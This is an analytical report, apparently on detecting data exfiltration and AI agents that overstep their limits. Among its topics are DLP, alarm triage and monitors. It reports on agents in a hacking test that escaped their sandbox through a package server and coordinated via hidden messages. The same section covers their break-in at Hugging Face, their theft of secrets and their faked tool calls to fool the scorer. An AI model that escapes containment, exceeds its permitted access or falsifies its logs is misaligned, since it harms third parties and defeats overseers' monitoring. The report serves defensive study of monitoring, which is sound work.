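| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 answers | 0% at 0.0096 | 0% at 0.0238 | 2% at 0.0464 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 answers | 6% at 0.0103 | 100% at 0.0258 | 100% at 0.0474 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 answers | 0% at 0.0068 | 0% at 0.0165 | 0% at 0.0304 |

No innocent stream triggered an alarm. The earlier three-class rule, used as an immediate alarm, missed every stream from senders without the seed because it labelled their mismatches suspicious but never dangerous.

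Knowing the seed helped the sender much more on some models than on others. The monitor caught every Qwen3-32B stream at 0.0258 bits per token but no Qwen3-30B-A3B stream at the higher rate of 0.0304. Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. They had three to four times as many innocent mismatches per token as the other two models, including more at wide gaps, which made leaks harder to detect. This may be because rounding differences can change which parts such a model uses, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design is responsible.

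The 200-fold slowdown result also used Qwen3-30B-A3B. The two results are compatible because a check can make a leak very slow without detecting it. At 0.0304 bits per token, a service that sends 250 billion tokens a day would leak just under a gigabyte a day, so leaking a terabyte of weights would take almost three years.

The experiment gives stronger evidence for the detection results than for the absence of false alarms. For each model, all 1,000 innocent streams were drawn at random from the same 250 answers, so they provide far less evidence than 1,000 separate streams would. The 1% bound comes from the proof, and the experiment only shows that nothing went obviously wrong. All four models are small and the prompts came from a public collection of chats, so the results may differ for long agent sessions.

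### Small secrets, many servers and changing traffic

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that leak rates of a few hundredths of a bit per token may slow the theft of weights enough but don't protect small secrets. An alarm can also come too late to protect a key. Judging by average answer length, the senders without the seed would have leaked about 16 to 92 bytes before the median alarm, depending on the model. In three of the four cases, that is enough to send a whole 40-byte key. For Qwen3-32B at 0.0258 bits per token, the alarm came after a median of 85 answers, when about 120 bytes would have leaked.

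Rinberg and colleagues mention that the company could hold each answer until the replay finishes. But this would delay answers for every user, and it can only stop an answer that is suspicious enough by itself.

The 1% bound applies to a single running score. A company with 1,000 servers that keeps a separate score for each could expect up to five false alarms from the betting alone. Raising the threshold from 200 to 200,000 brings the combined risk across all servers back to 0.5%, plus the 0.5% for calibration if the servers share one calibration. Because the score grows by multiplication, the higher threshold only roughly doubles the number of answers needed to catch a steady leak. Few of the detectors in the earlier sections can reduce false alarms this much with so little extra data.

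The bound applies to the chance of raising a false alarm, not the chance that a given alarm is false. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an intruder ever captures the server, and the monitor would certainly catch the leak, then with a 1% false alarm risk, an alarm has only about a 9% chance of being real.

The guarantee also assumes that later traffic resembles the innocent answers used for calibration. A new model, different hardware, a software update, a change in what users ask, or users who choose prompts to suit their purposes can all change the rate of innocent mismatches. The company then has to recalibrate, perhaps separately for each type of work. Each calibration brings a new 1% risk of a false alarm, so with weekly recalibration the chance of at least one in a year could be as high as 41% if the weeks are independent.

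Calibration also requires a period when the company knows the server is clean. If the intruder is already on it, the monitor's baseline for normal noise may include the leak.

Replay verification detects only servers whose output differs from what the model would have written. If a hidden instruction on a web page causes an agent to put a password in its answer, the trusted copy of the model receives the same instruction and produces the same password, so every token matches. Replay also misses an agent that uploads a confidential file because it misunderstood its task. Catching these cases requires checking the text's content and destination.

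## Data-loss prevention and alert handling in working organisations

Many organisations already use data-loss prevention (DLP) tools, which check the content and destination of outgoing data and block or report sensitive material. A typical target is an employee who attaches the wrong file to an email. The same tools can check an AI agent's uploads, but most DLP methods look for copies, and agents rewrite what they read far more often than people do.

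### How DLP recognises sensitive content

The simplest method searches for text in a known format. A payment card number usually has 16 digits, and the last one is a check digit calculated from the others. A random 16-digit number passes that check one time in ten, so if a company's agents write 10,000 order numbers of that length in a day, about 1,000 will look like card numbers. Tools reduce these false alarms by also requiring a known card prefix, or a word such as "expiry" nearby. Access keys are often easier to detect, because many providers begin their keys with a fixed string that rarely occurs by accident. This probably helps explain why Uber's key filter raised only 6 false alarms while finding 206 real keys. Pattern matching can't detect a secret with no fixed format, such as a product plan.

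In exact matching, the organisation registers real data, such as its customers' account numbers, and the tool stores a hash of each value, which is a short code calculated from it. The tool then hashes the values in outgoing text and looks for matches. Random numbers almost never match, so most false alarms come from real data in a legitimate place, such as an invoice that shows a customer's own account number. Common surnames also match constantly, so a sensible rule requires matches on several fields from the same record. The tool misses any data that nobody registered, including the details of customers who joined after the last update.

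Document fingerprints extend this to longer texts. A 1,000-word document contains 993 overlapping runs of eight words. The tool hashes these runs, usually keeps only some of the hashes, and raises an alarm when enough of them match an outgoing file. One changed word affects at most eight runs, so a lightly edited copy still matches. Shared wording causes false alarms. A confidential contract has many of the same standard clauses as a public one, and a company's private code often includes open-source files.

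When a DLP tool uses sensitivity labels, a person or a program marks files as confidential. The tool reads the label without judging the content, so labelling mistakes cause detection mistakes. It raises alarms on harmless files if staff mark everything confidential to be safe, and it misses secret files that nobody labelled.

Learned classifiers are the most flexible option. Developers train one on examples of, say, source code or medical notes, and it scores new text by its similarity to those examples. It can recognise a document that nobody registered or labelled, but it may confuse a published contract with a secret one because the two look much alike. The error rate also matters more than it does for exact matching. With 100,000 outgoing messages a day, a 1% false alarm rate means about 1,000 false alarms daily.

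Suppose an agent reads a 40-page confidential plan to buy a supplier and writes in a new file, "The purchase should close in March for about $200 million." The sentence contains no card number or registered value and probably shares no eight-word run with the plan, and the new file has no label. A classifier might recognise the subject as a business deal, but the same sentence could appear in a newspaper, and it is secret here only because the agent got it from the plan.

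A system can give each output the strictest label of anything the agent has read, but this causes many false alarms. An agent that opens one confidential file in the morning will have all its output labelled confidential for the rest of the day, however harmless. Starting a fresh session for each task limits the problem, as long as the agent doesn't carry notes from one session to the next.

### Where the check happens

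Data-loss prevention software on the device can tell which program opened a file, but for agents the organisation has to build this software into every sandbox. A decrypting proxy applies one set of rules to all the machines behind it.

The third place is the cloud service that stores the files. There the tool can check sharing settings as well as content, so it can detect that an agent has made a confidential folder public. It often detects the problem only after the file has arrived, and it normally covers only accounts that the organisation administers, not a staff member's personal account on the same service.

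The organisation also has to choose between blocking suspicious transfers and only reporting them. Only blocking is fast enough to stop a key from leaking. But when the system blocks transfers, each false alarm interrupts someone's work, and a blocked agent may try again in a different way, which can raise several more alarms for one harmless task.

### How Google missed, and then found, Linwei Ding's uploads

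Court records describe how controls of this kind performed against one Google employee, Linwei Ding. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, which gave him legitimate access to confidential information about them.

Google used a data-loss prevention (DLP) system to monitor and log certain transfers to and from its network. It also logged staff activity, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Automated tools and human analysts regularly checked badge and login records for suspicious activity, and the security team would get an alert if someone's account logged in from one place while their badge was used in another. Google also limited network access for employees travelling to China, and only staff whose work required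 it were supposed to have access to the most sensitive material.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Ding uploads more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account |
| June 2022 | A Chinese start-up's chief executive emails him about a job as its technology chief |
| By 30 May 2023 | He has founded his own AI company in China |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents that company to investors in Beijing |
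| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files, to a second personal account, while in China |
| 8 December 2023 | Google, having detected the December upload, questions him, and he signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| About 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, suspends his access, searches his network history and finds the earlier uploads |

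Around the same date, investigators watched footage from the entrance to Ding's building. A colleague had scanned Ding's badge on three days in December, at his request, to make it look as if Ding was at work in the United States.

The jury found that he had stolen trade secrets about Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and a custom network card. The files held no model weights. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the total at more than 2,000 pages. Even if each file were a megabyte, which is only a guess, 1,000 files over 346 days would average about 3 megabytes a day, far too little to stand out in the upload rankings described earlier.

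The content checks failed for a different reason. Eslinger (2026), in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*, reports testimony from a Google security manager that Ding had copied the material in a way that removed the information identifying it as Google's. A check that depends on that information can't detect material copied this way. Document fingerprints might have detected it, because the wording was still there, but only if Google had registered those documents and compared them with what he uploaded.

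Google's document labels may have been unreliable even before the engineer copied anything. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the defence told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that nobody seemed to understand the rating system. The defence had reason to exaggerate, but if even half of this was true, a tool that relies on labels would have worked poorly.

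Google's monitoring did work in December 2023, when the company noticed an upload and questioned Ding within six days. He said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. The first search of his network history that the indictment describes came three weeks later, after Google heard about the Beijing presentation. In the meantime, judging by the dates the Department of Justice gives, he signed a statement that he had deleted everything and then downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

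About 19 months passed between the first upload and its discovery. Google could reconstruct the thefts only because it had kept its logs that long. If it had deleted them after 90 days, the search on 29 December would have reached back only to the end of September and missed the entire first series. Such a search is a small effort compared with the damage, so a confirmed unauthorised upload seems reason enough to run one at once, whatever the person says. For an agent, that would mean searching the earlier sessions of every copy that had the same instructions and access.

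A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he meant to benefit China's government, but found enough evidence for the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one year minus a day and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

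### What analysts make of their alarms

Google's investigator received a true alarm that had an innocent-sounding explanation. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives and investigates an organisation's alarms, must decide many times a day whether to accept such an explanation, and it is usually correct.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners complained of very high false alarm rates, but the study is qualitative, so the 99% in the title should not be read as a measurement. Its most useful finding is that many of these "false" alarms were what Alahmadi and colleagues call benign triggers, meaning that the tool had correctly detected what it was meant to detect, but the activity was legitimate in that organisation.

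The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers, which are correct but harmless alarms, matters a great deal for exfiltration. If DLP flags a confidential file that an agent sent to the company's lawyers at a manager's request, a better fingerprint will still flag it. Only information about the request can remove that alarm. Benign triggers also affect reported precision. Uber's system has a precision of 34% if they count as errors and 41% if Uber leaves them out.

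For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues worked with the SOC of an American supercomputing centre with more than 17,000 users. They collected 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, roughly 60,000 to 80,000 a day. They also had reports on 227 successful attacks over two decades, or about 11 a year. At that average rate, the centre would have had at least two million alerts for every successful attack, though a single attack can cause many alerts. Yang and colleagues classify failed attack attempts separately. Alerts about these attempts are correct but often need no action.

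Some of this workload comes from how people write detection rules. *Ruling the Unruly* finds that rules cause significantly more unnecessary work if they look for an indirect sign of an attack, don't limit repeated alerts, or don't separate successful attacks from failed ones. Broad rules, which many people write hoping to catch more attacks, also add work. A SOC that applied the study's design principles reduced its workload without losing coverage.

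In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from their own organisation and asked whether each one indicated a real security problem. The employees were correct in 83% of their decisions but could rarely give a correct justification. The sample is small, so the true accuracy rate could be quite different.

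The base rate affects analysts just as it affects software. Suppose an analyst correctly judges 83% of true alarms and 83% of false ones. In the example company, where one alarm in 11,000 is true, the analyst would pass on 17 false alarms a day. Only about one in 2,300 of the alarms passed on would be real, roughly five times the original proportion.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared two groups of participants who judged simulated alarms. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. The group with more false alarms had 47% lower median precision and took 40% longer. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alarms they recognised.

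The lower base rate, meaning the share of alarms that are true, could explain the whole drop in precision without any fatigue. An analyst with the constant 83% skill above has a precision of 83% when half of the alarms are true and 44% when 14% are, which is also a fall of 47%. The extra time is harder to explain by the base rate.

Other evidence also indicates that rarity makes people worse at judging alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* describes an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), who trained one group on alarms of which 52% were real threats and another on a set with only 12%. Both groups then judged a new set with 32%. The group that had seen more threats in training caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms. Another experiment, by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015), found that knowledge of the specific network improved decisions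 more than general expertise did. An outside SOC that doesn't know what a company's agents are supposed to do would therefore start at a disadvantage.

### Staffing for 100 alarms a day

The example company gets 100 false alarms a day from its million agent sessions. At ten minutes each, investigating them takes 16.7 hours a day, or about 6,080 hours a year. An analyst who spends six hours of an eight-hour shift on investigations, five days a week for 44 weeks, investigates for 1,320 hours a year. The company therefore needs five analysts (4.6 rounded up).

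Keeping one person on duty day and night also takes roughly five people. That provides 18 hours of investigation a day, and the alarms take up 93% of that time. If 150 alarms arrive on Monday, the team ends the day seven hours behind, and with 1.3 spare hours a day it needs more than five days to catch up. If an attempt raises an alarm on Monday evening, the team might not look at it for a long time unless it sorts the queue by urgency.

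The detector catches 0.9 attempts in 100 days. If five analysts share the alarms, each sees one real attempt about every 18 months, after about 11,000 false alarms. The training experiment suggests that this gives them very poor practice at recognising real attempts. The company could plant realistic test attempts among the alarms to give analysts more examples to learn from and to measure how many they recognise.

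Ten minutes may also be too low an estimate. In that time, an analyst could see that an agent uploaded a log file to a known service. For an unfamiliar upload, the analyst may have to read hundreds of agent steps and ask the user what they wanted.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

How long intruders remain undetected gives a rough idea of how well all these defences work together. Google's security company Mandiant publishes figures on this each year from its own investigations. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident work in 2025. The median dwell time, the time between the start of an intrusion and its discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, it was 122 days.

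| Who first reported the intrusion | All 2025 cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| Another outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Victims first learned of the intrusion from outsiders, including the attackers, in nearly half of all cases. Mandiant reports that organisations found 43% of intrusions themselves in 2024, so they seem to be improving. The median dwell time was nine days when the victim discovered the intrusion, compared with 25 days when an outsider other than the attacker reported it.

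Under the volume caps discussed earlier, how much of a model's weights an intruder can take depends on how long they stay. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder who stays 14 days can take at most 14% of a one-terabyte model, while one who stays 122 days has time to take all of it.

The median leaves out intrusions that nobody discovered, which have the longest dwell times. If one intrusion went undiscovered for every two discovered, the true median would be the 75th percentile of the discovered cases, which must be at least 14 days and is probably much longer. The figures also cover only organisations that called in Mandiant. Ransomware lowers the median too, because attackers who want a ransom have to announce themselves.

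The 52% figure is also not the detection rate of network monitoring, because an organisation may discover an intrusion when an employee notices a strange login or a server crashes. The cases are mostly break-ins by people, who may need days to explore a network, while an AI agent that oversteps its task may start and finish within one session.

### Decoy files and credentials

A defender can avoid much of the work of sorting alerts by planting decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. A decoy file might look like a list of passwords, while a decoy credential grants no access but raises an alarm when someone tries it. Decoys don't require a definition of normal traffic, and they work for secrets too small to trigger any volume limit.

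Decoys raise a few false alarms, but they come close to Ulvila and Gaffney's hypothetical detector that raises none. Suppose one innocent session in 100 million tries the decoy key, and 30% of real exfiltration attempts do. Over 100 days, the example company would get an average of one false alarm and 0.3 true ones, a precision of 23%, compared with 0.009% for the ordinary detector.

That result depends almost entirely on how rarely innocent sessions set off the decoy. Backup programs and search tools open every file they can find, and some agents read far more than they need, as the coding assistant that leaked passwords did. If one innocent session in 100,000 sets off the decoy, false alarms rise to 1,000 in 100 days and precision drops to 0.03%. An alarm on the use of a fake key should therefore be much more reliable than one on opening the file that contains it. But it comes later and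 misses any attempt that never uses the key.

Tests of AI models give some idea of how often an agent would go after a decoy. OpenAI's test had a forbidden target much like a decoy, which GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The attack rates in that test show that a decoy that works well on one model may catch nothing from its successor. They are not detection rates, because a run in which the agent leaves the target alone may contain no misbehaviour to detect. Astra may have behaved better, or it may have suspected a test, and a company can't tell which from a silent decoy. The experiment also provides no data on how often innocent sessions touch a decoy by accident. A company has to measure that on its own traffic, which takes as many sessions as testing any other detector with a very low false alarm rate.

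Decoys would probably have been of limited use against Ding, because he took documents from his own field that he had permission to read. A fake chip specification among documents open to 160,000 people would attract curious colleagues as well as thieves.

### Language models that sort alarms

The other way to raise precision is to have a language model read each alarm before a person does. The model receives the alarm, the surrounding records and the relevant company policy, and returns a verdict with reasons. Unlike a volume detector, it can compare an upload with what the user asked for, which is needed to dismiss false alarms.

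Results from live systems are mixed. Microsoft's system had high precision, but only on incidents already under investigation. At Uber, where two language models check ordinary agent sessions, about half the alarms that reached analysts were still false.

Uber's own benchmark gave no sign of this, since the system flagged none of its 260 harmless tasks. But zero out of 260 is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 1.2%, which could mean more than 100 false alarms a day at 10,000 daily sessions.

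The sorting model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the detector. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 ordinary sessions but 1 in 20 of the detector's false alarms. Of 10,000 false alarms, 500 would remain, instead of the 10 expected from the rate for ordinary sessions. A company should therefore test the model on alarms from its own detector, because in this example a test on random sessions would underestimate the remaining false alarms by a factor of fifty.

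Errors on real attempts can overlap for other reasons:

- If a hidden instruction on a web page misled the agent, and the alarm record includes that page, the sorting model reads the same instruction. Removing the page protects the model but also takes away context.
- If the agent and the sorting model are versions of the same model, they may find the same bad justification convincing.
- If the company trains the sorting model on analysts' past verdicts, the model learns their mistakes too. When only one alarm in 11,000 is true, a model that always answers "false" would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

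An agent's written reasoning is especially hard to use as evidence. It may show why an upload was legitimate, or it may contain a plausible excuse like the one Ding gave Google's investigator. The model should check the reasoning against something the agent didn't write, such as the user's original request.

If the model dismisses 90 of the 100 daily alarms, an analyst can review the remaining ten in 100 minutes. Rechecking ten of the dismissed alarms, chosen at random, would take another 100 minutes, so one person could still do the whole job in a shift.

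Those random rechecks would catch a model that often dismisses alarms for bad reasons, but they would almost never turn up a real attempt. If the model wrongly dismisses 10% of true alarms, the example company misses a real attempt about once every three years. Rechecking one in nine dismissed alarms would find such a case roughly once in 27 years. The company could learn much sooner whether real attempts are being missed by running a test with 29 planted attempts, like the one described earlier for a single detector, provided it sends them through the detector and the sorting model together.

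## Incidents in which agents reached outside their sandbox

Planted attempts show whether a detector and its analysts can recognise what a tester thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes without anyone having planned it, and OpenAI later published enough dates to show when each alarm came and what staff did about it. The agents were taking ExploitGym, the hacking test described earlier, in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could install software through an internal package server that had internet access, and they used that server to reach the internet.

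### From the first sighting to the response

The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices that an agent is leaving messages for other agents and that agents have reached the internet against the rules | The leaders who handle the July outage do not know how significant this is |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm about a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for open network services | Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
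| 5 July | The package server has crashed under heavy agent activity, and an alarm follows | Responders find that agents have administrator control of the server, take it offline and rebuild it |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access through the rebuilt server | None |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None from OpenAI |
| 19 July | An alarm reports unusual calls to the service that manages accounts and permissions | Responders start stopping the runs |

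The port-sweep alarm came two weeks before the breach, which left plenty of time to act on it. The response came on 19 July, 22 days after the alarm and 11 days after agents regained internet access. The breach had begun eight days earlier, and Hugging Face had already ended it.

Eleven days is slightly shorter than the 14-day median that Mandiant reported for intrusions in 2025. But these agents worked much faster than most human intruders, going from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

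Even the last response was slow by that standard. The alarm came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

The 19 July alarm concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems, not outgoing volume or the Hugging Face break-in. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Willison, who built a timeline from OpenAI's conference talk, writes that the company learned of its own role after it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

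### Files too small for a cap on weights

OpenAI gives the sizes of two private files that the agents took from Hugging Face, 16 megabytes and 731 megabytes. Both belonged to a security benchmark similar to ExploitGym. The cap of 10 gigabytes a day used in the earlier examples would make the theft of a terabyte take 100 days, but it would hardly have delayed these agents. At that rate, the smaller file takes a little over two minutes to transfer and the larger one an hour and three quarters.

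A cap on OpenAI's outgoing traffic might not have counted either file. The 731-megabyte file travelled into OpenAI's network, and the 16-megabyte file went from Hugging Face's systems to a public page on Hugging Face's own site. The traffic leaving OpenAI was presumably mostly requests and commands, plus at least one of OpenAI's own secrets, a signing key for the package server. Such a key is at most a few kilobytes. When an agent steals from someone else, an egress monitor at the agent's end may record very little of the theft.

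Hugging Face was better placed to see the files leave, but it hosts models and datasets, so a 731-megabyte download is normal there. The upload ranking described earlier often left an office machine that sent 500 extra megabytes outside the top five, and a server that routinely sends out data would probably rank far lower with a similar increase.

After the intrusion, records of traffic volume helped investigators establish how much data had left, once they knew where to look. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, reports that network flow logs rule out a bulk copy of an internal database that the agents had read.

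### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alarm. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sort its security records to separate real signals from daily noise, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. When OpenAI (2026) first described the incident on 21 July, it said its own security team had discovered the activity internally, and it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the agents on Hugging Face's side.

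The company's technical timeline is less flattering to its defences. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including the preparations outside Hugging Face, according to the timeline's summary as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. According to further passages quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside. Most of their actions led nowhere, and defenders had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes.

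Malicious events were common during those days, unlike the example company's single attempt in 100 million sessions. Of the recovered actions, 7,677 took place on 11 July alone. Each event was weak evidence of an intrusion, but together they could have been overwhelming evidence. If each suspicious event only doubled the odds of an intrusion, 14 independent events would multiply those odds by about 16,000. Combining the evidence this way requires a system that can recognise related events, and in this case the events were spread across different machines and logs.

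noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools did produce signals, but that the alerts didn't get the severity they deserved, so nobody assembled the full picture while the attack was running. The disclosure credits the same kind of correlation with finding the intrusion. Both accounts can be right if the correlation worked, but late. The break-in also began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

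Content inspection would have worked poorly too. A plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded their data. The traffic also went through well-known public services, which would pass a site reputation check.

Part of the attack ended for reasons unrelated to detection. METR found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. That was 21 hours after the first breach and more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. METR suspects that some outside process ended these runs, but it doesn't know which. If these agents had kept running, Hugging Face might have faced a much larger attack on Sunday and Monday.

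### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Mostly with the help of AI agents, they read about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 took part in these exchanges, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

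The most worrying finding for anyone designing a monitor is that agents faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 of them, so those logs gave a false picture of what the machine had done. METR describes all the cases it found as obvious, small-scale tests, but it can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. The agents faked the calls to fool the test's automatic scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to deceive people.

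OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But METR found the faked output in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. These statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one METR received.

The finding makes it harder to check an overstepping agent's network traffic against its logged commands. If the agent can alter its command log, the comparison is still useful, mainly because the network record comes from equipment the agent doesn't control. That is a good reason to keep records of agents' connections, even if those records are rarely the first sign of a problem.

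The investigation also gives some idea of the cost of understanding a true alarm. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits, 8,000 times the $50 assumed earlier for checking one alarm. Its analysis agents made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time.

METR did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, because that question was outside the agreed scope. The evidence on detection and response therefore comes almost entirely from the two companies involved.

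### Did detection fail, or the handling of true alarms?

There is a strong case that detection worked but people failed to act on it, and that a better detector would not have helped. Staff had seen forbidden internet access by the end of May. The port-sweep alarm on 27 June was a true positive, and responders diagnosed it correctly. They also found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages, but they let the run continue. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage still didn't know about those exchanges or didn't realise how much they mattered.

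OpenAI's accounts differ on how serious the lapse was. The company wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

The decision on 27 June is easier to understand from the on-call person's point of view. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so an alarm about a port sweep during the test looks a lot like a benign trigger, meaning a correct alarm about permitted activity. The sweep stayed inside the research network, and nobody knew of an outside victim at the time.

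But detection failed later. OpenAI's timeline lists no alarm between 8 July, when agents regained internet access, and 19 July. During that time the agents made requests to outside sites through the package server, took over accounts at other companies, broke into Hugging Face and brought back a 731-megabyte file. OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but the agent then went through the package server. Nothing in the published record suggests that the blocked attempt led anyone to investigate.

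One of the earlier alarms concerned scanning inside the network and the other followed a server crash, so they weren't egress alarms either. If the agents had been less active, the server might not have crashed, and OpenAI might not have discovered on 5 July that the agents controlled it.

So the handling of alarms failed in June and detection failed in July. Stopping one run on 27 June probably would not have prevented the breach either, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. OpenAI did respond firmly on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the rebuilt server's start. To prevent the breach, staff would probably have had to suspend the whole test until the sandbox no longer depended on a server with internet access.

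Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The next escape came two days after the rebuild, which is consistent with that view.

### A monitor improved with hindsight

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It now says that its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

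The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning that what they were doing was outside their task. METR found that they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even while they researched ways to fake their commands. A monitor that reads this reasoning can see "potentially outside intended scope" next to an attempt to use a stolen password, which is far better evidence than an encrypted connection to a familiar website.

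The number of agents would also have made detection easier, as with the bursts of attempts described earlier. If its misses were independent, a monitor that catches only 1% of misbehaving agents would have a 39% chance of catching at least one of the roughly 50 that were exchanging messages within the first few hours. An incident of this size is therefore fairly easy to detect.

This also makes it a weak test. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's ability to find the behaviours in this incident. Testing the improved monitor on the same incident is close to tuning a system on its own test data, which is one of the errors that Arp and colleagues found throughout security research. The result shows that the monitor can recognise an attack that OpenAI has already studied in detail. It is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next attack,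 especially if that attack involves a single agent sending out a single key.

OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for the monitor. A system that paged someone about every ExploitGym run would have caught the July attack too. A better test would keep the monitor's settings fixed, run it on new planted attempts, and count how often it pages staff about ordinary security tests.

Agents regained internet access about 76 hours before the breach, so a page one day before it could have come as late as two days after they got out. A day is still plenty of time to stop a run. But the responders on 27 June had two weeks and understood much of what was happening, so the value of an early page depends on what staff are required to do when it arrives.

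### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

OpenAI's most severe alarms now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

On 27 June, staff needed a reason to stop the run. The new rule would have required a pause unless they could show that the alarm was false, which they couldn't have done because it was true. If the rule had applied to the alarm at 12:03 on 19 July, the pause would have come by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

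This assumes that the alarm would have been rated severe, but a port sweep inside the network during a hacking test might not have been. Staff might also have accepted "this is part of the test" as proof that the alarm was false, and then the rule would have changed nothing in June.

The staff time and delays depend mostly on the false alarm rate. The table uses the example company's million sessions a day and three assumptions: every false alarm takes the full 30 minutes, staff fail to clear one in five within that time, and each pause lasts four hours.

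| False alarm rate per session | False alarms | Staff time | Pauses | Hours of paused work per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day | 50 hours a day | 20 a day | 80 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day | 5 hours a day | 2 a day | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 a day | 30 minutes a day | 1 every 5 days | 0.8 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 every 100 days | 30 minutes every 100 days | 1 every 500 days | 0.008 |

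If the rule raised 100 false alarms a day, the company would need at least two people working on them at all times, but one a day would be only a small nuisance.

The scope of each pause matters just as much. Eighty paused hours spread over a million sessions are trivial if each pause stops only one agent's run. But if each pause stops the whole research cluster, two a day would take up a third of the working time, and 20 would keep the cluster stopped almost permanently. OpenAI is building tools that can stop work by task, agent or type of workload, which should let responders stop less of it. But a pause that was too narrow would have left most of the 1,200 agents running.

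Suppose a pause costs $10,000 and prevents a breach that would cost $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. At the example company, one alarm in 11,000 is true. After staff clear four fifths of the false alarms, about one in 2,200 of the remaining alarms is true, so the rule would still cost more than it saves. In the high-risk security tests described earlier, about one alarm in 13 was true even on the pessimistic assumption, so pausing would save far more than it costs. The rule therefore makes most sense for workloads like ExploitGym.

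The breach itself caused a pause much longer than four hours. OpenAI shut down all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Quite a few unnecessary pauses would have caused little disruption by comparison.

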